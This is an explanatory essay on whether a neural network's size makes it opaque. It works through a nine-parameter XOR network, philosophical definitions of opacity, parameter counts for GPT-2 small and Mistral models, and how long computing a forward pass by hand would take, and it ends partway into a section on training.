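# Does size make a neural network opaque? Parameter counts, calculation by hand, and inference-opacity

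## What does it mean to call a neural network opaque?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, into another, such as a probability for each possible diagnosis. Its behaviour depends on internal numbers called parameters. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples, so no programmer chooses them one by one. These networks now classify images, translate and write text, and predict the shapes of proteins.

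Neural networks have a reputation for being opaque. The complaint is that people can see a network's input, its output and every number in between, and still cannot tell why that input led to that output. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* gives an example from particle physics. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register about 600 million collisions a second, and software has to discard all but about 100 of them. Physicists have considered using neural networks for the sorting, since they are faster than the older procedures. Some of their colleagues object that nobody could then reconstruct why the software kept one collision and discarded another.

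People usually attribute the opacity of neural networks to size. Large language models have billions of parameters, more than anyone can take in, so on this view nobody can explain what the models do. Whether that is right depends largely on what "opaque" means, and people have used the word in several senses. These are easier to tell apart in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### A network with nine parameters

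The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, each of them 0 or 1. It returns 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute it by way of two intermediate quantities, h1 and h2:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2h2

ReLU ("rectified linear unit") leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. The inputs x1 and x2 form the input layer, h1 and h2 are the two units (or neurons) of a hidden layer, and y is the output layer. A weight is a parameter that multiplies a value as it passes from one layer to the next. A bias is a parameter that the network adds to the total arriving at a unit.

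Some of the parameters don't appear in the formulas, because nobody writes out a multiplication by 1 or an addition of 0. Each hidden unit has one weight for each input, so there are four of these weights, all equal to 1. The biases of the hidden units are 0 and −1. The output has two weights, 1 and −2, and a bias of 0. The network therefore has nine parameters, and training could have set any of them differently.

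The calculation that takes one input through the network to an output is a forward pass. Here are all four:

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can easily explain why this works. The unit h1 counts the ones. The unit h2 rises above 0 only when both inputs are 1, and the weight of −2 then cancels the count of 2. Without the ReLU function, the network would compute (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1), which is 2 − x1 − x2, and would return 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are 0. Other weights would not help, because without a nonlinear function such as ReLU the output always has the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c. For any formula of that form, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0), but exclusive-or requires those sums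 to be 0 and 2.

A large network has far more units in each layer and many more layers than a small one ("deep" refers to the number of layers). Each layer's output is the next layer's input. The forward pass still consists mostly of multiplications by weights, additions, and simple nonlinear functions.

Somebody chose the nine numbers above by thinking about the problem, but developers of large networks start from random parameters and improve them by gradient descent. The software takes a small batch of training examples, runs the forward pass on each, and measures the error with a loss, such as the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. For every parameter, it then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little, and moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose that the output weight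 on h2 were −1 instead of −2, and that a batch held only the input (1, 1). The network returns 2 − 1 = 1, but the correct answer is 0. The gradient for the weight on h2 is 2 × (1 − 0) × h2 = 2, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight from −1 to −1.2, closer to its correct value. But the same step also changes the other eight parameters, and it lowers the output weight on h1 from its correct value of 1 to 0.6. Later batches have to correct this. Training repeats the process for thousands or millions of batches, often with several passes over the data, and the final parameters can depend on the order of the batches.

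### Two models with a reputation for transparency

Arguments about opacity need something to compare networks with, and the usual choices are small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers.

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then tests that end in an answer. A tree for exclusive-or tests x1 and then x2. If x1 is 0, it returns the value of x2; if x1 is 1, it returns the opposite value. Standard learning algorithms use counts over the whole training set to choose, at each branching, the feature that best separates the examples. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, hold that people can understand both how the learning builds a tree and how the tree makes predictions. They add the reservation "at least for small trees", and much of the later argument depends on it.

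Naive Bayes is a way of classifying things by multiplying probabilities. Take a spam filter with a training set of 20 emails, 10 of them spam and 10 ordinary. The word "prize" occurs in 6 of the spam emails and 1 of the ordinary ones, and the word "meeting" in 2 of the spam emails and 4 of the ordinary ones. A new email contains both words. For each class, the filter multiplies the share of that class in the training set by the share of its emails that contain each word:

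- spam: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06
- ordinary: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.02

The probability of spam is therefore 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75%. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent within each class, which they seldom are in real emails. This assumption allows a very short explanation of the result. "Prize" favours spam by 6 to 1 and "meeting" favours an ordinary email by 2 to 1, so together they favour spam by 3 to 1. Anyone with the 20 emails can recount every parameter, in any order, and get the same result.

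This simplicity limits what a Naive Bayes classifier can learn. In the exclusive-or table, each input is 1 in half of the rows with output 1 and in half of the rows with output 0, so a classifier trained on those four rows returns 50% for every combination of inputs.

### Inference-opacity and training-opacity

We can explain the verdict on the email by the weights of its words, or by how the old emails led the filter to give "prize" so much weight. Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, based two definitions on this difference, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) includes them in an overview of the debate.

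- A model is inference-opaque if experts cannot, upon inspection, say why in general it gives the outputs it does for its inputs.
- A model is training-opaque if experts cannot, upon inspection, say how in general its parameters came from its training data.

Søgaard illustrates the contrast with a doctor who has diagnosed cancer. The doctor can explain the diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour, or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer. If a network made the diagnosis, the first kind of explanation would identify the features of the image that raised the output for "cancer" and show how they did so. The second would identify the training examples that pushed the parameters to their present values, since old scans can affect today's output only through the parameters they helped to set.

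A hospital could have one explanation and lack the other. If it kept a complete log of the training, with every batch in order, its engineers could replay how each parameter reached its value and still might not know what about a scan raises the output. If instead the network were as simple as the one for exclusive-or and the hospital had deleted the training records, any expert could see what the network responds to, but nobody could say which patients' data made it respond that way.

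In the definitions, "upon inspection" means that the expert may read the parameters and follow the calculation, so a model is not inference-opaque merely because its owner keeps it secret. But the phrase sets no time limit and does not specify which tools are allowed. One expert with a printout and an afternoon will explain less than a team with a year and software for switching off units one at a time. The definitions do not settle whether the team's work still counts as inspection, and the answer affects which networks count as opaque.

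Søgaard's phrase "in general" rules out being able to explain only a lucky case. The nine-parameter network, for example, outputs 0 for (0, 0) because nothing above 0 ever enters the calculation. Someone who could explain only that output would not know why the network computes exclusive-or. Creel makes a similar objection to accounts that equate transparency with following a calculation from one input to one output. A badly tangled program may still have one easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message, and being able to trace that path should not make the whole program transparent. In her view, requiring someone to trace every path does not fix the account, because the possible inputs are endless and a person who wanted to be sure of having covered all the paths would already need to know how the parts of the program fit together. Søgaard's wording does not specify how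 many exceptions a general explanation may have, so it is unclear whether an account that fits 95 outputs out of 100 would count.

### Other ways of dividing up opacity

The philosophical debate about opaque computing began with computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. Epistemic opacity is a wider notion than Søgaard's pair, since it applies to any process and can vary from person to person. Beisbart and Räz apply Humphreys's notion to deep networks and find them opaque in both training and inference, because no human can follow the calculations of training, or of a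 single prediction, within a reasonable time.

The word "relevant" causes a problem, which Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, presents as a dilemma. If we divide a simulation into a few large steps, a scientist can know something about each of them, so the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. The same problem applies to a forward pass, which can be counted as one step or as billions. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This is close to inference-opacity, but it is a matter of degree, while Søgaard's definition is yes-or-no.

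Creel divides the subject by the level at which knowledge is missing.

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the program as a whole carries out. Climate models often lack it, because programmers have patched them over the years with fixes that have no basis in theory.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found coding errors in standard cosmology software only when they computed the same model with two packages and compared the results.
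- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope on a balloon, and no study of the program text would reveal it.

Having one of the three does not guarantee having another. Creel notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results from it, and she counts knowledge of either as functional. Both halves of Søgaard's pair therefore belong to the functional level.

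Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, distinguishes opacity about how a network learns (how-opacity) from opacity about what it has learned (what-opacity). How-opacity is close to training-opacity. What-opacity overlaps with inference-opacity, but Doboszewski and Elder rightly call such distinctions related but not equivalent. For example, a network might predict cancer partly from the make of the scanner, because the hospital with the sickest patients happened to use one make. An expert might be able to say which pixels raise the output without realising that those pixels reveal the scanner's make, and so would still not fully understand what the network had learned.

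The last division concerns why a system is opaque to someone. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine ‘thinks’*, writes about systems with social consequences, such as credit scoring, search engines and spam filters. She distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy on the part of companies or states, by technical illiteracy, and by a system's scale and complexity. One cause can be present without the others. Doboszewski and Elder mention COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Its documentation indicates that the model is not too complicated to follow, but outsiders cannot inspect it because it is proprietary.

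### What publishing the weights changes

Some developers publish their networks' parameters, usually under the name "open weights", though the releases include the biases too. Publishing the parameters of a model like COMPAS would remove most of its opacity. Publication ends secrecy about the parameters, but a company can still keep its training data secret. Publication also does not address technical illiteracy, because a file of numbers is no use to a reader who does not know what a weight is.

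Having a network's weights reduces opacity at some of Creel's levels but not all. Weights usually come with the code that runs them, which helps with structural opacity. They contain no record of which machine and input produced a particular output, so run opacity remains. On functional opacity, Creel writes that a person with the weights and the input data could, at least for smaller networks, trace the response of every neuron and so predict how the network will classify a new image. In all but the smallest networks, however, it would still be unclear why the classification succeeded and how much each neuron contributed to it. Beisbart and Räz agree that knowing the parameters is not enough, because the neurons interact in ways too complex for scientists to match the activity inside the network with features that people recognise in the data.

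Publishing a network's weights does not change its inference-opacity, because the definition already assumes that the expert can inspect the model. Publication only lets more experts try to understand it. Training-opacity also remains, because the weights are the end state of training and don't record the batches that produced them. For example, nobody could tell from the nine numbers of the exclusive-or network whether a person chose them or gradient descent found them. Epistemic opacity in Humphreys's sense decreases slightly, because each weight can now be examined individually, but knowing all of them is much harder when there are billions. Søgaard attributes inference-opacity to the number of weights alone.

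## How is the size of a network measured?

People who call a network large usually mean that it has many parameters. Anyone who knows the network's layout can calculate its parameter count before training. In a dense layer, every unit receives a value from every unit in the previous layer. A dense layer that turns m values into n values therefore has mn weights, one for each pairing, and n biases, one for each unit, which makes mn + n parameters. In the exclusive-or network, the hidden layer has 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 parameters and the output layer has 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, for a total of nine.

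Because m and n are multiplied, parameter counts grow quickly. For example, a network might take a 28 by 28 pixel image as input, have one hidden layer of 100 units, and output a score for each of the ten digits. Its hidden layer would have 784 × 100 + 100 = 78,500 parameters, and its output layer another 1,010. In a network with many hidden layers, doubling the number of units in every layer roughly quadruples the parameter count.

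### The parameters of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It is tiny by today's standards, but it has the same basic parts as much larger models. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, it handles up to 1,024 of them at a time, and it represents each one as a list of 768 numbers. These settings determine the whole count:

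| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Twelve blocks | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
| Final normalisation | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

The embeddings are two tables with rows of 768 numbers, one with a row for each token in the vocabulary and the other with a row for each position in the text. Each block has an attention stage, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward stage, which works on each token separately. The tutorial *Counting Number of Parameters in GPT2* gives 2,362,368 parameters for the attention stage of each block and 4,722,432 for the feed-forward stage. Both counts follow from the rule for dense layers. The feed-forward stage, for example, has one layer from 768 to 3,072 units and another from 3,072 back to 768. Each block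 also has two normalisation steps, which bring the 768 values into a standard range and have 1,536 parameters each.

The parameter count depends partly on how the model reuses its parameters. GPT-2 scores the possible next tokens using a table of 50,257 × 768 numbers, called the output head. It reuses its token embeddings as this table, so the online calculator *GPT-2 Parameter Counter* lists 0 parameters for the output head. With a separate output head, the model would have 163,037,184 parameters, but each forward pass would take the same number of steps.

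A model with a simple structure can also have many parameters. *Building intuition about LLM parameter counts* (2026) describes a model with the settings of GPT-2 small that has 77 million parameters but no transformer blocks, only token embeddings and a separate output head. Without attention, it can base its prediction only on the current token, so it can learn only which tokens tend to follow which.

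### Total and active parameters

Many recent language models use only a small part of their parameters for any one token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a block has many feed-forward networks (the "experts"), and a small routing layer picks a few of them for each token. The active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion total and 52 billion active parameters for the company's largest open-weight model, plus 1.6 billion for the part that processes images. Mistral AI's page for the October 2026 preview version gave 49 billion active parameters. According to Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026), only the 52 billion figure includes the embedding and output layers. Each token goes through 4 of 128 experts and one expert that all tokens share.

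The two counts rank the company's other models differently. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives the figures for Large 3 and the 14-billion-parameter Ministral, and its model card *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* gives those for Small 4. The figure for Medium 3.5 comes from a third-party catalogue, LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
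| Mistral Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 52 billion |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | about 128 billion |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Ministral 14B | 14 billion | about 14 billion |

Medium 3.5 and Ministral 14B are dense models, meaning they use practically all of their parameters for every token. Medium 3.5 has about an eighth of the total parameters of Large 4 but more than twice as many active ones. Small 4 has more than eight times the total parameters of Ministral 14B but fewer than half as many active ones.

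These comparisons are possible because Mistral AI publishes its parameter counts. Most developers of closed models, whose weights the public can't download, publish neither the total nor the active count, and the figures that circulate for those models are guesses.

### Operation count

The operation count is the number of elementary steps in one prediction. A dense layer from m to n units takes about 2mn operations, since each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. GPT-2 small therefore needs about 250 million operations to process a token. But attention also multiplies values from the current token by values from earlier ones, which involves no parameters. With the settings above, this adds about 18,000 multiplications for the first token of a text and about 19 million for the 1,024th, although the parameter count stays the same.

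A model can also use the same parameter many times in one forward pass. Weights & Biases' *Pretraining a 124 M Parameter GPT 2 Language Model* mentions ALBERT, a language model that shares parameters across layers to reduce its parameter count. If GPT-2 small used one set of block parameters twelve times, its parameter count would fall from 124 million to 46 million, but its operation count would stay the same. Image filters reuse parameters even more. A filter that computes a weighted sum of each pixel and its eight neighbours has only nine weights and a bias, but applying it to a picture with a million pixels takes about 18 million operations.

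A decision tree can contain many numbers but use only a few of them for each prediction. A full tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no tests has 1,048,575 tests and 1,048,576 possible answers, about 2.1 million numbers in all. One prediction uses 20 of the tests and one of the answers.

### Description length

Description length is the length of the shortest exact specification of a model. A layer whose weights form a 10,000-by-10,000 identity matrix passes on its 10,000 input values unchanged. It has 100 million weights, nearly as many as all of GPT-2 small, but one line specifies them all: a weight is 1 if its row and column numbers are equal, and 0 otherwise.

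If somebody shuffled the rows of this matrix at random, a specification would also have to give the new order, which takes about 118,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. If somebody filled the matrix by tossing a coin for each entry, almost certainly no description would be much shorter than the full list of 100 million bits, because there are far fewer short descriptions than possible matrices. Fewer than one in 500,000 possible matrices have a description at least 20 bits shorter than the full list.

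Mathematicians call this quantity Kolmogorov complexity. It depends a little on the language of the description, and no program can compute it for every object. For a trained network we can usually only give an upper limit. The parameters of GPT-2 small, stored at 16 bits each, take up about 249 megabytes, so its description length is at most that plus the length of the code that runs it. The true figure may be far lower, but nobody knows. Pruning or distilling a network usually doesn't lower this upper limit, because the smaller version only approximates the original and the specification has to be exact.

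Here is how the four quantities compare for the examples so far:

| Model | Parameters | Active parameters | Operations | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity layer | 100 million | 100 million | 200 million | one line |
| Image filter, million-pixel picture | 10 | 10 | 18 million | a few lines |
| Tree with 20 levels | 2.1 million | 21 | 20 | up to the whole tree |
| GPT-2 small, one token | 124 million | 124 million | about 250 million | unknown, at most about 249 megabytes |

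The identity layer has no biases here, and its operations include all the multiplications by 0, which a person would skip.

### Different parameters, same function

Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. In the exclusive-or network, for example, we can swap the two hidden units, as long as each one keeps its incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight. This changes the order of the formulas but not the outputs. A layer of n hidden units has n! such orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). For 10 units, this is 3,628,800. For the 3,072 units in the middle of one feed-forward stage of GPT-2 small, the number of orderings has more than 9,000 digits.

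Søgaard mentions these orderings as a reason it can be hard even to decide whether two networks compute the same function. He writes of a layer with n parameters, but n has to be the number of units, because moving single parameters generally changes the function. For example, if we swap only the two output weights of the exclusive-or network, y becomes −2h1 + h2, and the output for (0, 1) is −2 instead of 1.

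Networks with ReLU units have a further redundancy. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. We can therefore double a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output. In the exclusive-or network, h2 becomes ReLU(2x1 + 2x2 − 2) and y becomes h1 − h2, and the four outputs stay the same. Any other positive factor also works, so there are infinitely many equivalent settings.

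Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe equivalences that neither reordering nor rescaling can produce. Some of them arise when the inputs of a layer are never negative, as is the case for any layer that comes after a ReLU layer. A unit whose weights and bias are all at least 0 then never has anything to cut off, and it can make up for changes in other units. The exclusive-or network, whose inputs are 0 or 1, has an equivalent of this kind:

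- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
- y = 2 − h1 − 2h2

The outputs are still 0, 1, 1 and 0, but the incoming weights of h2 have changed sign, which multiplying by a positive factor could not do. The explanation of the network changes too, because h2 rises above 0 only when both inputs are 1 in the original and only when both are 0 here. Two experts could each explain their own copy correctly and disagree about what h2 is for.

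Other equivalences arise only when layers combine. A first-layer unit may change its behaviour at a point where all the second-layer units it feeds are switched off, so the change never reaches the output. Gegenfurtner and her co-authors construct networks that have redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling, although no pair of neighbouring layers has any on its own.

All this makes the raw count a poor guide to the number of distinct functions, but large networks are still not simple once the redundancy is removed. Rescaling makes one parameter redundant for each hidden unit, which is 100 out of 79,510 in the digit network. Reordering also saves little. Choosing the order of the units freely in all twelve feed-forward stages of GPT-2 small would shorten its description by about 374,000 bits, compared with the roughly 2 billion bits its parameters take up.

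Two networks can be easy to compare even when their units can be ordered in a huge number of ways. For typical ReLU networks with one hidden layer and unrestricted inputs, reordering and rescaling are the only redundancies. We can therefore bring the units of both networks to a standard scale, sort them, and compare the two lists. With ten units, this avoids trying 3,628,800 orderings. For typical parameter settings in one family of three-layer networks, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two networks are equivalent. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. They do not have such a result for deep networks in general.

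### What each measure would predict about opacity

If opacity depended on parameter count alone, the identity layer would be nearly as opaque as GPT-2 small. That is hard to believe, since anyone can explain the identity layer's output. GPT-2 small would also become more opaque if it had a separate output head, even if the head were an exact copy of the token embeddings. Parameter count seems a better guide to opacity when the parameters have no pattern that an expert could use to summarise them.

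Description length gives the right result for the identity layer but probably the wrong one for random networks. Suppose a network has the layout of GPT-2 small, but its parameters come from a random-number generator. A short program can specify all 124 million parameters by giving the layout, the generator and its starting number, so the network would count as transparent by this measure. Yet it is doubtful that anyone could say why the network ranks one token above another, except by going through the calculation, because a short description of how to produce the parameters need not explain what they do together.

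Measuring size by active parameters would rank Mistral Medium 3.5 as more opaque than Mistral Large 4, and Ministral 14B as more opaque than Mistral Small 4. This measure may be reasonable for explaining a single token, because the unused experts had no part in computing it. But inference-opacity concerns why a model gives its outputs in general, and other tokens use other experts. Suppose, as a simplification, that a layer picks 4 of its 128 experts at random for each token. After 100 tokens, it will have used about 96% of them. A general explanation of the model would therefore have to cover nearly all of its parameters, however few are active for each token.

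If opacity depended on operation count, the tree with 20 levels would be highly transparent, since anyone can follow 20 tests, and the ten-parameter image filter would be opaque. GPT-2 small would become more opaque as its input text grew longer. These results make most sense if understanding a prediction means following its calculation from start to finish, as it does for Beisbart and Räz.

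## Could a person compute a large network's output by hand?

A patient person who can multiply, add and look up values in a table could in principle carry out a neural network's forward pass with a pencil. In 1936 Alan Turing defined computability by analysing a human computer, someone who writes symbols on squared paper and follows fixed rules without needing insight into the problem. He later called a person carrying out a program in this way a "paper machine". A neural network is a program of this kind, so whether a person could compute its output in practice depends on how long the work would take.

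### The time for one token

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a language model's forward pass takes 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters excluding embeddings, plus a smaller amount for attention. The estimate leaves out scoring the possible next tokens, which a person would also have to do. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes this step, at two operations for every weight in the output head. Scoring accounts for almost a third of the operations in GPT-2 small.

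Suppose that a person takes ten seconds to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, and never stops to eat or sleep. One token then takes 39 years:

| Part of GPT-2 small | Multiply-and-add steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve blocks | 84.9 million | 26.9 years |
| Scores for 50,257 tokens | 38.6 million | 12.2 years |
| Total | 123.5 million | 39.1 years |

The nonlinear functions would add little to the calculation time. The feed-forward stages apply one 36,864 times per token. At a minute each, using a printed table of values, these steps would add less than a month per token.

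Computing one token by hand with the preview version of Mistral Large 4, which has 49 billion active parameters, would take 490 billion seconds, or about 15,500 years.

These figures assume that the token is the first in its text or that someone has already worked through the tokens before it. For a new text of ten tokens, a person would have to work through the blocks of GPT-2 small for all ten and then score the possible next tokens once, which would take about 280 years. A text of 1,024 tokens would take about 30,600 years, a tenth of it spent on attention. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, omits attention from its compute estimates because attention typically accounts for less than 10% of the total.

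A person with a narrower question can skip part of the calculation. For example, they need only two of the 50,257 scores to find out whether GPT-2 small ranks "cat" above "dog" as the next word, assuming each is a single token. The last stage then takes about four hours instead of 12 years, but the blocks still take 27 years.

### How fast did human computers work?

Ten seconds is an assumption, but it can be compared with historical records, because until the mid-twentieth century "computer" mainly meant a person. Cooke-Yarborough (1953), in *The Harwell Computer*, describes a slow early machine at the British atomic research centre in Harwell that took 10 to 15 seconds to multiply or divide eight-digit numbers, which he calls comparable to a normal desk calculator. The Computer Conservation Society's website gives five to ten seconds for a multiplication on the same machine.

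In 1952 the mathematician Bart Fossey used a mechanical calculator to work through the same problem as the Harwell machine, and he kept up with the machine. According to a post for the Computer History Museum, he was checking it for rounding errors and stopped after ten minutes because he was satisfied, though in the popular version of the story he gave up exhausted after half an hour. A mechanical calculator can keep a running total of products, so the additions take almost no extra time. A network's parameters also need only three or four digits, not eight. Ten seconds for each multiplication and addition therefore seems realistic for someone with a desk calculator, at least for ten minutes at a time.

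People without a calculator were probably slower. Daston (2017) writes in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that the workers on a French project of the 1790s performed about 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. If one worker did that many in eight hours, each operation took about 29 seconds, though the numbers had 14 or more decimal places.

The fastest people are much quicker. According to World Mental Calculation's *Fastest Possible Processing Speed of the Human Brain*, the record holder Jeonghee Lee can add ten ten-digit numbers in ten seconds, which amounts to 100 one-digit additions. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine one-digit products and about as many additions, so someone working at Lee's pace would need about two seconds, though nobody could keep up that pace for years.

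A person would also need rest. Daston describes Edwin Dunkin, who started as a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838, aged seventeen, and calculated from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. with an hour's break. The observatory cut the working day to eight hours that same year. The table therefore also gives the times for a person who works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 2,000 hours a year.

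| Seconds per step | GPT-2 small, no rest | GPT-2 small, 2,000 hours a year | 49 billion active parameters, no rest | 49 billion active parameters, 2,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 years | 34 years | 3,100 years | 13,600 years |
| 10 | 39 years | 172 years | 15,500 years | 68,000 years |
| 15 | 59 years | 257 years | 23,300 years | 102,000 years |
| 30 | 117 years | 515 years | 46,600 years | 204,000 years |

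One person could compute a token with GPT-2 small by hand in a working life only if we assume they calculate fast enough. The larger model would take longer than a working life at any plausible speed.

People also make mistakes. *1953 OARAC Computer* describes a publicity contest in which six adults tried to square a ten-digit number. All six failed, and the one who came closest had forgotten to carry a 1. A person who made one mistake in every 10,000 steps would make about 12,000 mistakes in computing one token with GPT-2 small. Some would be harmless, such as a wrong last digit, but a misplaced decimal point could change every later layer. In the eighteenth century, the organisers of the British *Nautical Almanac* had two people calculate each month's tables independently and a third compare the results. The same precaution would at least double the work of computing a token.

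### Networks small enough to finish

The exclusive-or network has six weights, so a forward pass takes a minute at one step per weight and ten seconds per step. The digit network with one hidden layer of 100 units needs 79,400 steps, or 28 eight-hour working days. A person would probably finish much sooner by skipping the blank pixels, which have the value 0 and so add nothing to the sums.

There is also a language model of manageable size. Karpathy, in *microgpt*, presents a program of 200 lines that trains and runs a tiny relative of GPT-2 without any other software. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and teacher, released it in February 2026. It learns from a list of 32,000 names and invents new ones letter by letter. The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026) lists its settings: one block, a width of 16, and a vocabulary of 27 tokens, made up of the alphabet and a marker for the start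 and end of a name. Its 4,192 parameters divide up as follows:

| Part of microgpt | Parameters | Steps per token |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 27 × 16 = 432 | 0 |
| Position embeddings | 16 × 16 = 256 | 0 |
| Attention stage | 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Feed-forward stage | 2 × 16 × 64 = 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Output head | 27 × 16 = 432 | 432 |
| Total | 4,192 | 3,504 |

The embeddings require no multiplications because the person only looks up the right row. Comparing tokens with each other adds 32 steps for the first token, 64 for the second, and so on. The first letter of a name therefore takes 3,536 steps, or just under ten hours. A six-letter name plus the marker that ends it takes about 71 hours, or nine working days.

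Human computers regularly did calculations of this length. During the Second World War, they calculated shell trajectories for US Army tables that showed gunners how far a shell would fly at each angle. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours as the time needed to calculate one trajectory with a desk calculator. At ten seconds per step, that is 4,320 steps, slightly more than microgpt needs to produce one letter.

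GPT-2 small would take too long to calculate in full by hand, but people can now inspect its calculation one piece at a time. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT's ancestor GPT-2 jammed into 1.25GB Excel sheet* (2024), the software developer Ishan Anand put the model into a 1.25-gigabyte Excel file. Office Watch reports that the file accepts up to ten tokens of input. Ten tokens would take about 280 years to process by hand, but Excel does the arithmetic and the user can follow it through the cells. Recalculating one hidden unit in a feed-forward stage by hand, from its 768 input values, takes about two hours. A user could therefore check any unit they chose, but only a tiny fraction of them in total.

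### Dividing the work

A calculation too long for one person may still be possible for many. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony reached this conclusion in the 1790s, when he had to produce a huge set of mathematical tables, including the logarithms of the numbers up to 200,000. According to an old account quoted in the Adam Smith Institute's *We have Adam Smith to blame for computing*, he realised he would not live to finish them even with three or four experienced collaborators. He then came across Adam Smith's description of how a pin factory divides its labour.

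Daston describes how de Prony organised his own factory in three tiers. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight people trained in analysis turned the formulas into long lists of additions and subtractions. Then 70 or 80 workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the sums, and the results filled seventeen folio volumes. De Prony remarked that the workers with the most limited intelligence made the fewest errors. At ten seconds per step, eighty people each working 2,000 hours a year could compute one token with GPT-2 small in just over two years, or a little over four if they did every step twice.

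Between journeys as an ambulance driver in France during the First World War, Lewis Fry Richardson calculated by hand how the pressure and wind had changed at two points on one day in 1910. Lynch (1993), in *Richardson's Forecast-factory*, estimates that this took him 960 hours, probably spread over about two years. Richardson then described a theatre of human computers, each working on a share of the world's weather, and estimated that 64,000 of them could calculate as fast as the weather changed. Lynch corrects the number to 204,800 for the whole globe. If the work could be divided evenly, 64,000 people could compute a token with GPT-2 small in five and a half hours, and a token with the model with 49 billion active parameters in about a year of ordinary working hours.

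Adding more people can only speed up the work so far, however, because each layer needs the output of the one before. GPT-2 small has 49 dense layers in sequence, four in each block and one for the final scores. With enough people, every multiplication in a layer could happen at once, though the final scores would require nearly 39 million people. They would still have to add up the products. Adding 768 numbers in pairs takes ten rounds, and adding 3,072 takes twelve. Multiplying and adding through all 49 layers takes about 560 rounds, so at ten seconds a round the token would take at least an hour and a half, not counting attention and normalisation.

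They would also have to pass their results to the right colleagues. *Faster, Faster*, the chapter on ENIAC in Paul Ceruzzi's book *Reckoners*, argues that human computing power had a limit because nobody could coordinate a very large team effectively. Ceruzzi compares this to replacing a diesel locomotive with horses, where you could hitch enough of them together but not make them all pull in the same direction. The estimates for 64,000 people are much more speculative than those for 80, because De Prony's 80 workers existed and Richardson's theatre was imaginary.

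### Training by hand

Training requires far more arithmetic than prediction. After each forward pass, the software calculates gradients in a backward pass. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* counts the backward pass as twice the work of the forward pass, because the software needs gradients for the intermediate values as well as the parameters. The total is about six operations, or three multiply-and-add steps, per parameter per training token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses this factor of six.

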